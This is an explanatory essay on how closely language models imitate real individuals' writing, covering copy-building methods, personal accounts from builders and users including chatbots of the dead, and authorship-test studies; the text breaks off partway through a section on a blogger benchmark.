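# How faithfully language models imitate a real person's voice, and why the copies repeat stock phrases

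## What an imitation of a real person consists of

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. That text includes letters, novels, speeches and forum posts by many people, and the program can write in many of their voices. Developers have used this ability to imitate particular individuals. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that draft emails in the user's own tone, predict the decisions of individual Supreme Court justices, simulate the attitudes of 1,052 real people for social research, or speak as someone's dead relative.

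A persona is any person or character that a language model speaks as. A copy is a persona meant to reproduce a particular real person. Its fidelity is how closely it matches that person on a stated measure. The measure matters because a copy can do well on one and badly on another.

### How a language model writes

The program writes one word at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as their example. For each word that might come next the model computes a probability: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your", 0.08 for "that". It then picks one at random in proportion to these numbers, so that "all" comes up 44 times in a hundred. The program adds the chosen word to the text and computes again. After "So long and thanks for all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77. (Strictly, the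 units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

If *c* is the text so far, the probability of a whole reply is a product of such steps:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | c) = p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model calculates each of these probabilities from the text so far, including the words it has just produced, and from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Imitating a person means shifting the probabilities towards the words that person would have chosen, and nearly every method does this by changing either the text or the weights.

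### Base models and assistant models

A language model is first trained only to predict the next word, over billions of words of text, and its weights are corrected when it predicts badly. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. According to Jurafsky and Martin, three further stages usually follow: training on instructions paired with good responses, training towards the responses that people prefer, and training on problems with checkable answers. These stages produce an assistant model, a helpful chatbot with its own default voice.

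Base models and assistant models behave differently when asked to continue a text in someone else's style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts and compared their continuations with the originals. Base models continued the text. Assistant models tended to summarise the passage or answer questions in it until a further instruction told them to continue in the same style. Most models then shifted the style in similar directions, for instance from involved and conversational towards informational, though some stayed very close to the original. The researchers call an assistant's default voice its "aidiolect", by analogy with a human speaker's idiolect. An imitation built on an assistant model has to replace this voice with that of the person it imitates.

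*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, offers one account of how a model comes to speak as anybody at all. They argue that a base model cannot predict the next line of a speech by Barack Obama without some internal model of Obama, so prediction training leaves behind a large repertoire of personas. Formally, the account treats this repertoire as a probability distribution and later training as evidence: each training example raises the weight of the personas that would have given that response and lowers the weight of the rest. The character that emerges is the Assistant, though the text of a conversation can still shift it. Studies of models' internal activity support this account. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in that activity that tracks how assistant-like the current persona is, and Marks and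 colleagues report that the same direction already exists in base models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits, taken from early in pretraining, still steer the finished assistant. But these results concern general traits and the Assistant itself, so they bear on copies of named individuals only by extension. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *The persona selection model*, expresses doubt about how complete the account is and whether it will still hold under heavier later training. A critical essay, *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, calls it an incomplete description of how AI behaves. If the account is right, a sample of someone's writing in the prompt is evidence about who is speaking, and it competes with a great deal of evidence from training that the speaker is the Assistant.

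### Ways to make a copy

The simplest way to imitate someone is to put their name or a description of them in the prompt and ask the model to write as that person. This needs no writing samples, but the model can draw only on the description and what it has already learned.

Prompting with examples adds samples of the person's writing to the model's input without changing its weights. A typical prompt, printed in *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), instructs the model to pick up vocabulary, sentence structure, cadence and tone from a handful of excerpts, without quoting them, and to paraphrase a given tweet in that author's voice. The paper tested up to twenty excerpts per writer and got the best results with five. It suggests that further excerpts may add little new information about style and may exceed the input length the model handles well. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues,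 2025) also used five samples for each of some 400 everyday writers of emails, blogs, news and forum posts, and found that more samples brought only limited gains.

With retrieval, the builder stores the person's past writing in a searchable archive, and for each new question a search program adds the passages closest in meaning to the prompt. The archive can be far larger than any prompt, but it has to contain something relevant to the question. In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) built an email assistant that uses retrieval, and found that retrieval alone supplied correct personal details but largely failed to reproduce the user's style.

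Fine-tuning trains a model further on the person's own text, which changes its weights. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, for instance, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) fine-tuned models on the complete works of well-known authors. Users of an email assistant type an instruction and expect an email back, so Nicolicioiu and colleagues had a language model write, for each old email, the instruction that might have produced it. They then trained on these pairs of instructions and emails.

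Adjusting every weight in a model with seven billion weights takes more than 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Nicolicioiu and colleagues, which is more than any ordinary home computer has. The usual way to reduce this is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. LoRA replaces a large table of numbers W in the model with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an add-on of width four holds 32,768, about a five-hundredth as many. *Panza* describes training with a relative of LoRA in 24 gigabytes, or in less than 15 with compressed weights, usually in under an hour.

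The amount of writing needed to imitate someone depends on how close the imitation must be. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found fewer than 100 emails generally sufficient for a credible email assistant. Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, tested what seems to be a harder task, producing text recognizable as a particular literary author's. They trained LoRA add-ons on ten authors and had a classifier, a program that sorts texts, guess which of the ten each output imitated. With 4,000 tokens of training text, the classifier was right 11 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Its accuracy rose to 44 per cent with 28,000 tokens and 88 per cent with the full 80,000.

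In the same experiment, five excerpts in the prompt gave 69 per cent, ten gave 68, and the author's name alone gave 26. The last figure probably understates how well a name alone works, because Liu and colleagues tested that condition on the chat version of the model and the others on the base version. Some of the gap may come from the chat version's assistant voice rather than the lack of excerpts.

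### Famous people and private people

Giving a model a person's name helps only if that person appeared in its training data. Obama's speeches and a great deal of commentary on them are on the web, and so very likely in the training data, but a private person's messages are not. Wang and colleagues say this is why models can mimic public figures fairly easily, and why success with public figures is little evidence that models can imitate anyone else. For a private person, the builder must supply everything through the prompt, the archive or the training text, and the model fills any gaps with whatever is probable for people in general.

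Prior exposure also complicates the evidence. When a fine-tuned model imitates Jane Austen well, the experimenter cannot easily tell how much it learned from fine-tuning and how much from earlier training. Liu and colleagues, who took all ten of the writers they studied from the free online library Project Gutenberg, acknowledge this problem and leave open whether their method would work for someone who has only a short essay to offer. Prior exposure does not guarantee a good imitation, either. Their chat model had very likely been trained on Austen and Woolf, yet it reproduced little of either writer's style when the prompt named her.

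### Style, opinions, knowledge and reasoning

Olteanu and colleagues divide what a system may imitate into form (how the person appears or expresses things) and content (what the person would say or do). For copies in text, it helps to divide content further into the person's opinions, knowledge of the person's life, and the ability to reason as the person does.

An invented example shows how a copy can get some of these right and others wrong. Marta, a retired bus driver, writes to her friends in short lower-case messages, often starts them with "mind you", and has argued for years against closing the high street to cars. A friend asks her copy about the council's plan to close it. The copy answers, "mind you, about time. close it and let folk walk." This is Marta's style but the opposite of her opinion. The copy could also get the opinion right and the facts wrong, by mentioning a bus route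 she never drove as if she had. Or it could get both right, because her old messages contain them, and still fail on a new question. Suppose that Marta judges every plan by asking who cannot walk that far. A copy that has stored her opinion on the high street, but not that habit, will have no basis for answering as she would about moving the hospital.

Style is harder to isolate than the example suggests. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes it as subtle and spread across a person's texts. It also mixes with subject matter. Liu and colleagues retrained their copies of P. G. Wodehouse and Jane Austen with the characters' names hidden from the learning process. The classifier had recognised both copies every time, but now recognised Wodehouse in 90 per cent of cases and Austen in 76 per cent. The researchers call the effect on style minimal,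 but a fair part of Austen's apparent style seems to have been names. Olteanu and colleagues also consider specificity, which is whether a trait is peculiar to the person. Millions of people write in lower case, so a copy of Marta that does the same has captured little that is distinctive about her.

Some experiments have separated these aspects on purpose. In IMPersona, an earlier study that *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises, copies chatted with people who knew the original. Some topics needed no personal facts, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and others did, such as a song that puts you in a good mood. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 72,652 of one volunteer's private messages, spanning ten years. They found that a LoRA add-on helped most with the tone and brevity of daily chat, retrieval helped most with opinions and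 preferences, and copies that combined the two did best overall. When asked whether big cities or smaller ones appealed more, the volunteer chose big cities without hesitation, but the copy with only the add-on replied, in a suitably chatty tone, that both had their appeal. This is a real but milder version of Marta's case. The study had only one volunteer, seven friends as judges and sixty questions, so the difference between the methods is more a good hypothesis than an established rule.

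Researchers have studied the imitation of reasoning less, and models do worse at it. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected papers by 217 AI researchers. They gave models a researcher's earlier work and asked how that researcher would approach a problem in a topic he or she took up later, so that a model could not score well by repeating old methods. Doctoral students graded 100 outputs from GPT-5.1, a leading model of 2025. They judged that 51 only imitated the earlier research, 38 attempted the researcher's way of thinking and failed, 9 bore no relation to it, and 2 succeeded. The graders agreed with one another only moderately, and the introduction to a published paper is a polished, indirect record of how its author thinks. Even if the graders missed several successes, though, the success rate would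 still be low. Fine-tuning one small model on all the researchers together lowered its score for following the researcher's logic from 2.98 to 2.72 out of 5, even though its word overlap with the real texts rose from 24 to 28 per cent and would have looked like progress on a measure of wording alone.

### Catchphrases and model phrases

Readers often complain that a model's imitations of a real person repeat themselves. A stock phrase is any wording that a model repeats too often. There are two kinds, with different causes.

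A catchphrase is an expression the real person uses. If Marta opens one in three messages with "mind you" and her copy opens every message with it, the copy is using a phrase of hers too often. It has become a caricature, an imitation that stays recognisable by exaggerating what sets the person apart.

A model phrase is one that the model tends to produce no matter whom it imitates. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) gives a clear example because no real person was involved. The experimenters had a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, produce metaphors for time. The metaphors varied when the model just completed a sentence. When the prompt contained examples or cast the model as an assistant, they fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a thief. If Marta's copy says that time is a thief, the phrase most likely came from the model, not from Marta. Such wording results from sharpening, which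 is any process that makes likely wordings more likely and rare ones rarer.

Telling these kinds of phrases apart requires counting both how often a phrase occurs in the person's own writing and how often the same model uses it when imitating other people. Without the second count, a phrase the model habitually uses will be mistaken for the person's catchphrase if the person happens to have used it once or twice.

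## What people report who built or used copies of real people

Many accounts of copies come from people who made one, usually of themselves, or who spent time talking to one. These people know the original better than an outside judge does, and they notice things that no test covers, such as a greeting the person would never have used. A single account can show that a failure happens but not how often, because its author chose to try a copy and chose which outputs to show. It can rarely show why the failure happens, because builders tend to change several things at once. Models have also improved so fast that a failure from 2022 or 2024 may no longer occur in a copy made today.

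### Frank, the copy of a blog

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist spent years running a Tumblr bot that readers called Frank. It began as a base model fine-tuned on nostalgebraist's own blog to amuse the blogger and some friends. The first versions used GPT-2, a very weak model by present standards. Their posts reproduced surface features of the writing, along with names and ideas that nostalgebraist had often written about in the mid-2010s, but made little sense.

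Frank's posts became more coherent as nostalgebraist moved the bot to better base models, ending with a version of Llama 1 that has 13 billion weights. But Frank had become popular, and nostalgebraist now wanted it to entertain Tumblr at large. Each new round of fine-tuning therefore used more text from other people's blogs, until nostalgebraist's own was "just a pinch of salt in an ocean". Frank came to sound like a generic Tumblr post, even when the prompt gave nostalgebraist's username. In the last few rounds, nostalgebraist added a final stage of training on the original blog alone, and the bot sounded much more like nostalgebraist again.

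The order plausibly matters because each stage of training moves the weights towards the text used in that stage, so a small amount of personal text probably counts for more at the end than as a tiny part of a large mixture. The evidence for the recovery, though, is nostalgebraist's own impression.

Frank's published posts are also a poor guide to what the model had learned. For each post the model generated about ten candidates, and several small programs chose among them. The most important one predicted how many likes and reblogs a post would attract. If that prediction alone had decided the choice, about 65 per cent of the published posts would have come from the top tenth of all drafts by predicted engagement (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and one in a thousand from the lower half (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). According to nostalgebraist, this selection made Frank very funny and was a large part of why it was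 still not a close imitation. Even a perfect model of the blog would have seemed like somebody else after such a selection, unless the blogger had also written ten drafts of every post and published the one most likely to be popular.

### Copies trained on messages, notes and blog posts

Jan Kirchner, then a doctoral student, wanted a copy of himself that could extend his own notes. He describes in *Making of #IAN* how he fine-tuned GPT-J, an open base model, on about 50 megabytes of his emails, chat messages and notes. The model produced a string of loosely connected thoughts on polarisation, with references to the bloggers Scott Alexander and Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen. Kirchner thought the output looked a lot like his unedited notes. One of the connections seemed useful to him, and he could not remember having made it.

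Plain questions did not work. When Kirchner asked for the capital of Spain, the model replied with a long series of further questions. Base models normally do this, because one question usually follows another in a quiz or an exam paper, though Kirchner calls the model "distracted". When he typed the beginning of a sentence about the capital of Spain, it offered Seville on the first attempt and Madrid on the second. He got his best results by asking for lists and by running the same prompt several times, so he, too, was choosing among candidates. He adds that the model often described real people doing things they might well have done, but had not yet recounted a real event. Only a controlled experiment can show how much of this invention comes from the fine-tuning.

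The amount of training text seems to affect what a copy picks up. *Crafting a Personalized Language Model from Instant Messaging Conversations* describes fine-tuning GPT-3, a large model from 2020, on one person's chats. The model answered in the person's style after training on 1,000 examples. With 10,000, it also brought up subjects from earlier chats, though never in their exact words.

Lydia Nottingham fine-tuned a far stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on her blog posts. She liked the results, and thought the model could give roughly her views on subjects she had never considered. She credits much of this to posts about her own thinking. But a fluent paragraph on an unfamiliar subject may persuade its reader, who then thinks the view was hers all along. Writing down one's own answer before reading the model's would rule this out. Nottingham planned a similar test of whether the model could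 predict her reactions to things she had not yet come across.

### Working writers test their own copies

In *ChatGPT & Me. ChatGPT Is Me!*, Jenny List (2025) gave the model only her name to work from. She had written thousands of articles for the technology site Hackaday and assumed that ChatGPT had been trained on them. She asked it for 200 words in her voice about a failed Soviet Venus probe that was about to fall back to Earth, a story she had already covered.

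She recognised her casual tone and wordiness in ChatGPT's imitation. The wordiness was not just ChatGPT's own habit, because it wrote more tersely when asked to imitate her colleague Al Williams. The imitation missed her sentence structure and very British punctuation, and it used many more figures than she would have. She was most bothered that it drew no inferences. She had ended her own article by wondering who would own the probe if someone recovered it, while the imitation only summarised facts.

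Mike Masnick gave his model much more help, as he explained in Techdirt (2026), the technology blog he runs. His input included ten of his favourite articles, earlier posts on the same subject, the court ruling he wanted the new post to cover, and a "Masnick style guide". He had made the guide by having three language models each describe his style and a fourth program combine the results. He thought the draft was "decent" and far better than typical ChatGPT output, though he would have changed several things, above all a clichéd ending. The draft also had a joke line naming the "department" the post came from, a regular feature of Techdirt posts that he had not asked for.

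Masnick's draft had a point of view, unlike List's, because Masnick supplied one in his prompt. He told the model which passages of the ruling to stress and that the remedy should come across as a slap on the wrist. The model had to express his opinion in his manner, which is easier than working out what his opinion would be. The two trials also used different models nine months apart, so they cannot show how much the samples and the style guide contributed.

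In *I finally got ChatGPT to sound like me*, the blogger lsusr reports that asking for a post in lsusr's style produced "10% me and 90% generic drivel". To push the model away from the average blogger, lsusr had it describe what made lsusr's writing distinctive, then exaggerate those traits to the point of satire. lsusr judged that the model now had a decent grasp of the tone. But its writing had no jokes, communicated nothing indirectly, avoided going against consensus and lacked a point. In the comments, another writer said a friend had used language models to imitate him. The friend reported that every attempt with an assistant model was embarrassing, while a base model caught his voice almost at once. This report is second-hand and concerns one person, but it fits the idea that an assistant's default voice interferes with imitation.

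### Repeated phrases

The people who gave these accounts don't all complain about repetition, though it is a common complaint about AI writing. List doesn't mention any repeated phrases, although her 200-word sample describes the probe as "finally coming home" in the first paragraph and "finally coming back to Earth" in the last. Masnick objected to one cliché at the end of the draft, but he had already told his editing tool to avoid others, including the pattern "it's not this, it's that".

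The post that ChatGPT wrote as lsusr uses the "not X but Y" pattern at least seven times. It says, for example, that becoming rational is not about learning facts but about something deeper, that confusion is not failure but progress, and that paradoxes are not failures of logic but signposts. lsusr dismissed one of these passages as "word salad" but listed another among the parts worth keeping, so even a reader who knows the original well can overlook the pattern. Shawn Presser also encountered it. The instructions for his *HN Comment Simulator*, which generates comments in the voices of well-known users of the technology forum Hacker News, describe the pattern as the clearest sign of AI writing. Since it appears in imitations of different writers, it probably comes from the model rather than the writers, though none of the people making these imitations counted how often the writers themselves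 use it.

Presser's instructions also show how hard it is to remove model phrases without harming the imitation. The project supplies each user's comment history (about 7,100 comments for Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI) and a profile of the user's habits. According to one profile, Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and software, often reframes an issue with the words "The real question is not X, it's Y." The general list of phrases to avoid rules out both halves of that sentence. Another profile notes that the security researcher Thomas Ptacek uses long dashes, but instructs the model to leave them out. If the profiles are right, a copy of either man that follows the list will lack one of his real habits.

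To prevent "voice drift", the instructions tell the model to read ten to twenty real comments each time before it writes as someone. They also warn that one user's concerns may leak into the next user's comment. Presser did not measure any of this. The *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*, a reading list on models that narrow to a few typical outputs, lists the project's imitations of Branwen as "Hnsim: Gwern Branwen Persona Comments" (2026).

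A copy can also keep returning to one subject. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes a copy of a Russian scientist who died in 2022. The builder prompted recent models with material from a 4,000-page file of private messages, scientific papers and recollections from Kiriluk's mother. A close friend found the style, slang and range of interests highly accurate, but the conversation kept returning to the doctoral thesis Kiriluk had been about to defend when he died. He may have talked about it a lot at the time, but had he lived, he would have finished it or people would have stopped asking about it.

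The remedy in this case was a set of waiting periods. After the copy mentions Kiriluk's diabetes, for example, the program blocks that topic for the next 25 messages. Claude Code, the AI agent that wrote most of the software, described this mechanism, so the description is better evidence of the design than of its success. According to the same description, editing by one strong model "killed Igor's voice", and another model used alone made the text too clean.

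Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, build a copy from a very long prompt that lists the main facts about a person, who then corrects the copy's answers. They warn that a minor memory included among the main facts will come up far too often, and that adding the copy's best answers to the prompt as examples risks making later answers repetitive and less creative. In both cases the repetition starts with what the builder put into the prompt, but measuring how much comes from the prompt and how much from the model requires experiments that change one at a time.

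### Whether a copy can think like the person

Alexey Turchin also graded the copy of himself in 2024. In *Sideloading* he estimates that its answers about his life are 70 per cent correct, its style and personality are 20 per cent accurate, and its ability to produce original ideas is near zero. He was judging himself and states no procedure, so the exact figures mean little. Still, he rated the copy higher on facts than on style, which is the reverse of the usual impression that style is easier to copy. Turchin had written hundreds of thousands of words of facts for the prompt, and facts may be easier to write down than style and personality.

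A year later, users of the forum LessWrong argued about a more ambitious copy. The opening post, *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asks why nobody has made replicas of Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, to speed up research on AI safety. The post calls this "relatively easy" and claims that a leading model starts thinking like a person when given that person's writings and a clever prompt.

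The author's main evidence was a copy of himself that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in 2025. A program split eight megabytes of his text into pieces, had the model read each one and combined the results into one answer. The copy criticised ideas, moderated a group chat and helped design its own software. He reported that its answers were sometimes surprisingly good and reflected more than the obvious features of his mind. He thought that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model that could sometimes think like a particular person, and that earlier models only answered in roughly the right style.

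One critic replied that models tuned to speak like someone still make things up, lose track of the task and do not learn from experience, so they would be as poor at long research projects as other models of the time. Another participant, who often had models comment on drafts in the role of Yudkowsky, said the comments lacked the unusual insights that the real man often supplies. The participant suggested that it might help to have a thousand pages of unedited thoughts, which only Yudkowsky could write.

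The two sides were partly arguing about different abilities. A copy could answer a short question as Yudkowsky would and still be unable to do a month of research, because the research depends on the skill of the underlying model. AI agents have become much better at long tasks since 2025, so the critic's point about distraction is somewhat weaker now. The point about insight has held up better, since the leading model that Gu and colleagues tested rarely reasoned as the researcher would. The author's examples don't settle the question, because "sometimes" could mean one answer in two or one in fifty.

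In an older post, *I wanted to interview Eliezer Yudkowsky but he's busy*, a LessWrong user had GPT-3 play Yudkowsky, and readers disagreed about how the post presented the result. One found it so good that he half expected a twist about how the author had produced it. Another called the first version of the post careless and compared it to the way technology publications make results look better than they are.

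### Copies at work

Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital-currency company Circle, built an assistant from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). At first it helped him draft texts. He thought it captured his thinking and writing so well that he opened it to more than 1,000 employees, who can consult it before they bring something to him. For this use, matching his opinions matters most. An employee who drops a proposal after a negative response from the copy needs to know that Allaire would have responded the same way, and a convincing style doesn't ensure that.

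Lennybot, a copy of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, has about 100 conversations a day. When Sarah Kessler called it for her article and said she planned to sell peanut brittle to children, it disagreed and argued that her real customers were the parents. So a copy can disagree with a user, though one call can't show how often it does.

Some people refused to meet with a copy instead of the real person. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them meetings with his copy and concluded, "They actually want to meet me." A better imitation might not have helped, since students may want a lecturer's attention and connections as much as his advice.

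### Copies of the dead

People who talk to a copy of a dead relative cannot compare it with the original, and they tend to judge it by whether it feels right. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), 16 bereaved people exchanged text messages with two versions of someone they had lost. One spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about the person as a family archivist might. GPT-4 wrote the replies, and a researcher lightly edited and sent them. The model worked only from each participant's short description of the person's character and way of talking, without any of the person's messages or letters.

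This was often enough. One participant felt that he was actually talking with his grandfather, and another said that she was getting the closure she needed. Tone, word choice and rhythm mattered more to the participants than correct facts. A single wrong word could also break the illusion. One man's copy of his stepfather got the background right but opened with a greeting that the stepfather would never have used, and the man could not get back into the conversation. A woman accepted "mija", a Spanish endearment that her grandmother did use, but not the other Spanish phrases that the model added. The model seems to have exaggerated the grandmother's use of Spanish, as a caricature would.

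The copies sometimes resembled the person by accident. One participant's grandmother used to talk at people and hardly let them answer. The version that spoke about her in the third person resembled her more because it delivered monologues. A sense of presence is weak evidence of fidelity, since a few lines of description can produce it and it depends heavily on what the bereaved person brings to the conversation.

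For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to such a copy for at least a month, in most cases through Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. These users helped create the likeness themselves. One supplied a friend's habitual phrases. Another corrected the copy of her father: "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A third excused the copy's memory lapses because his uncle had been old. One woman was content to forget her father's stern side because she did not want him to become like that. Over time, a copy may therefore become less like the dead person and more like what the user wants. Li and Lan recruited on social media, which may have favoured people who already liked the technology.

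One participant showed the copy of her grandmother an old photograph. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that the participant had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She did not remember this, and could not tell whether she had forgotten it or the program had invented it. Li and Lan describe a general blurring of real and generated memories, but this is their only example of a user who could not tell the two apart. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), users who discuss chatbots of the dead report comfort, and one compares the practice to talking at a grave. Some also fear that the chatbot will overwrite their real memories.

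The philosopher Helena Ward calls this harm "mnemonic distortion" in a paper of November 2026, which SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) summarises. She argues that a copy presents true and invented statements about the dead person in the same voice and on the same screen, with nothing to distinguish them. A mourner who recognises the voice has a reason to trust the rest. If she is right, improving a copy's style without improving its facts makes it more misleading, because it removes mistakes that help people remember they are talking to a copy. For one man, a wrong greeting spoiled the illusion but also made it clear that he was not hearing his stepfather. Ward thinks the risk results from design and is therefore avoidable, and Li and Lan ask designers to consider how a copy should mark the memories it generates.

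## Authorship tests: does software attribute the copy to the person?

People who build a copy usually judge its style by ear. Forensic linguists, who advise courts on who wrote a disputed text, compare texts feature by feature because their evidence must hold up under cross-examination. According to Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, their work assumes that each person has an idiolect, a distinctive way of using language, and that its features recur steadily enough from text to text to allow a comparison. A combination of ordinary words identifies a writer more often than a single odd word does. In the Unabomber case, twelve items, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", together tied an anonymous manifesto to the writings of Ted Kaczynski. Very common words such as "the" and "of" also help because people choose them without thinking.

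Researchers test copies in two ways. In attribution, software picks which of several candidates wrote a text, while in verification it decides whether one particular person wrote it. Verification is usually harder for a copy to pass, because attribution only requires the copy to resemble the person's writing more than any other candidate's.

### From two texts to a verdict

Many recent tests use an authorship embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network on posts by many people so that texts by the same author get more similar lists than texts by different authors. LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), for example, was trained on Reddit posts. The individual numbers do not correspond to simple features such as sentence length or semicolon use, so comparing the lists can show that two texts differ but not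 how.

To compare two texts with the lists u and v, a program computes their cosine distance:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the lists treated as arrows. Arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and arrows at right angles have a distance of 1. For example, the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a distance of 1 − 24/25, or 0.04.

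A distance of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart people's texts usually are. Harshit Gupta and Shunichi Ishihara measured this in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, using Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 reviewers, with equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs. Same-author pairs were 0.197 apart on average, and different-author pairs 0.371. A threshold of 0.2648 separated the two groups best, so two texts closer than that are attributed to the same author. The groups overlap a little, but given one pair of each kind, LUAR places the same-author pair closer about 96% of the time.

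### Six models imitate 100 reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara then selected the 100 reviewers whose writing varied least between reviews. Any two reviews by the same reviewer in this group fell within the threshold, so a genuine new review would very probably pass the test.

They showed a model three reviews by the same reviewer, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a new one in a product category that none of the three covered. They repeated this with a second set of samples from each reviewer, and used two prompts with each set. The simple prompt told the model to learn the person's style and write. The complex prompt listed things to match, such as sentence rhythm and level of detail, and forbade copying sentences or phrases. This produced 400 texts from each of six leading models of January 2026. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the simple prompt first, then the figure for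 the complex one.

| Writer | Accepted as the reviewer's (%) | Sentences identical to one in the samples | Phrase overlap (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29 / 36 | 743 / 690 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 / 3 | 11 / 17 | 0.23 / 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 / 0 | 38 / 2 | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 47 | 0.29 / 0.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 | 0.15 / 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0 / 0 | 13 / 1 | 0.29 / 0.10 |
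| The reviewers themselves | – | 58 | 0.33 |

Across both prompts, Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5 per cent of the time and the other models between 0 and 2.5 per cent. The average distance from the samples was 0.300 for Gemini's texts, 0.377 for Claude's, and more than 0.43 for those of each of the other four models. Two different Amazon customers are 0.371 apart on average, so a stranger's review would typically have matched the reviewer at least as well as the texts from five of the six models did.

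The longer prompt made little difference, except to Grok, whose average distance from the reviewers rose from 0.447 to 0.532. Under that prompt, which banned copying, Grok also nearly stopped reusing the reviewer's sentences. This may have contributed to the rise, since favourite phrases are part of a person's style. But the ban cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 Pro cut its reuse just as sharply and came slightly closer to the reviewers.

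### What Gemini copied

Gemini's lead looks much less impressive beside the other columns of the table. Gupta and Ishihara searched each generated review for sentences from the samples. They also measured phrase overlap by breaking sentences into runs of three words. The overlap between two sentences is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs across both. A reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and the model wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The two sentences contain ten different runs and share five, so their overlap is 0.5. The table shows the highest overlap found for each author, averaged over all 100.

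Gemini reproduced 743 sentences word for word under the simple prompt and 690 under the prompt that told it not to. Its phrase overlap was above 0.90, compared with 0.33 for the reviewers' own repetition. Software tends to attribute a person's own sentences to that person. Gemini was also the only model whose texts came closer to a reviewer the more vocabulary they shared with the samples. Its 32.5 per cent does not measure how well it had learned to write like somebody, though how far that figure would fall without the copied sentences is unknown.

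The 100 reviewers reused 58 whole sentences between one set of three reviews and the other, even though the products differed. Most of the other models reused fewer, which is relevant to the complaint that copies repeat a person's catchphrases too often.

That comparison slightly favours the reviewers, because for each reviewer it uses nine pairs of texts for the human (three reviews against three others) but only six for the model (each generated review against three). Scaled down to six pairs, the human figure is about 39. DeepSeek's figure is roughly the same under both prompts, as is Grok's under the simple one. Claude and the two GPT models are still well below it.

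In single reviews, several models used too little of the person's phrasing. The copies could still be caricatures, because overlap depends on whether a phrase appears in the person's samples, not how often the copy repeats it. A copy could use one catchphrase ten times in a review and still have a low overlap score.

### Consistent writers and distinctive writers

The more a reviewer's six sample reviews differed from one another, the less the imitations resembled them. The rank correlation between the two measures, where 1 means they rank the reviewers identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated, was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for Grok and the GPT models. DeepSeek's was 0.23, which could be due to chance.

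Similar samples presumably give a model a clearer target. But part of the effect is geometric, because even a genuine new review is further, on average, from a scattered set of reviews than from a tight one.

Gupta and Ishihara measured how unusual each reviewer's style was by its distance from the styles of the nearest other reviewers, and found no significant relation between this distance and any model's success. If this holds outside product reviews, the consistency of Marta, the retired bus driver, matters more than her saying "mind you" when few other people do. All 100 reviewers were unusually consistent, so success rates for ordinary customers would probably be even lower.

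### The model's own voice

If an imitation resembles a person's writing less than a stranger's writing does, it probably contains traits of the model that produced it. Gupta and Ishihara trained a program to identify whether a review was written by a human or by one of the six models, and which one. Using only counts of words and word pairs, the program was right 87 per cent of the time, even though each model was supposed to be imitating 100 different people. Typography may explain some of this accuracy. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" appear twice in the list of the most useful words, possibly because the program counted straight and curly apostrophes separately.

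Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, ran a similar test on 50 bloggers from the years around 2000. Qwen 3 32B, a fairly small open model, received a neutral summary of a real post and wrote a post on the same subject. In three conditions it also received information about the blogger: five sample posts, a style profile that the model wrote from the blogger's posts, or samples alongside posts by other people whose style it should avoid. Sawant reports similarity (1 minus the cosine distance), so higher numbers are better.

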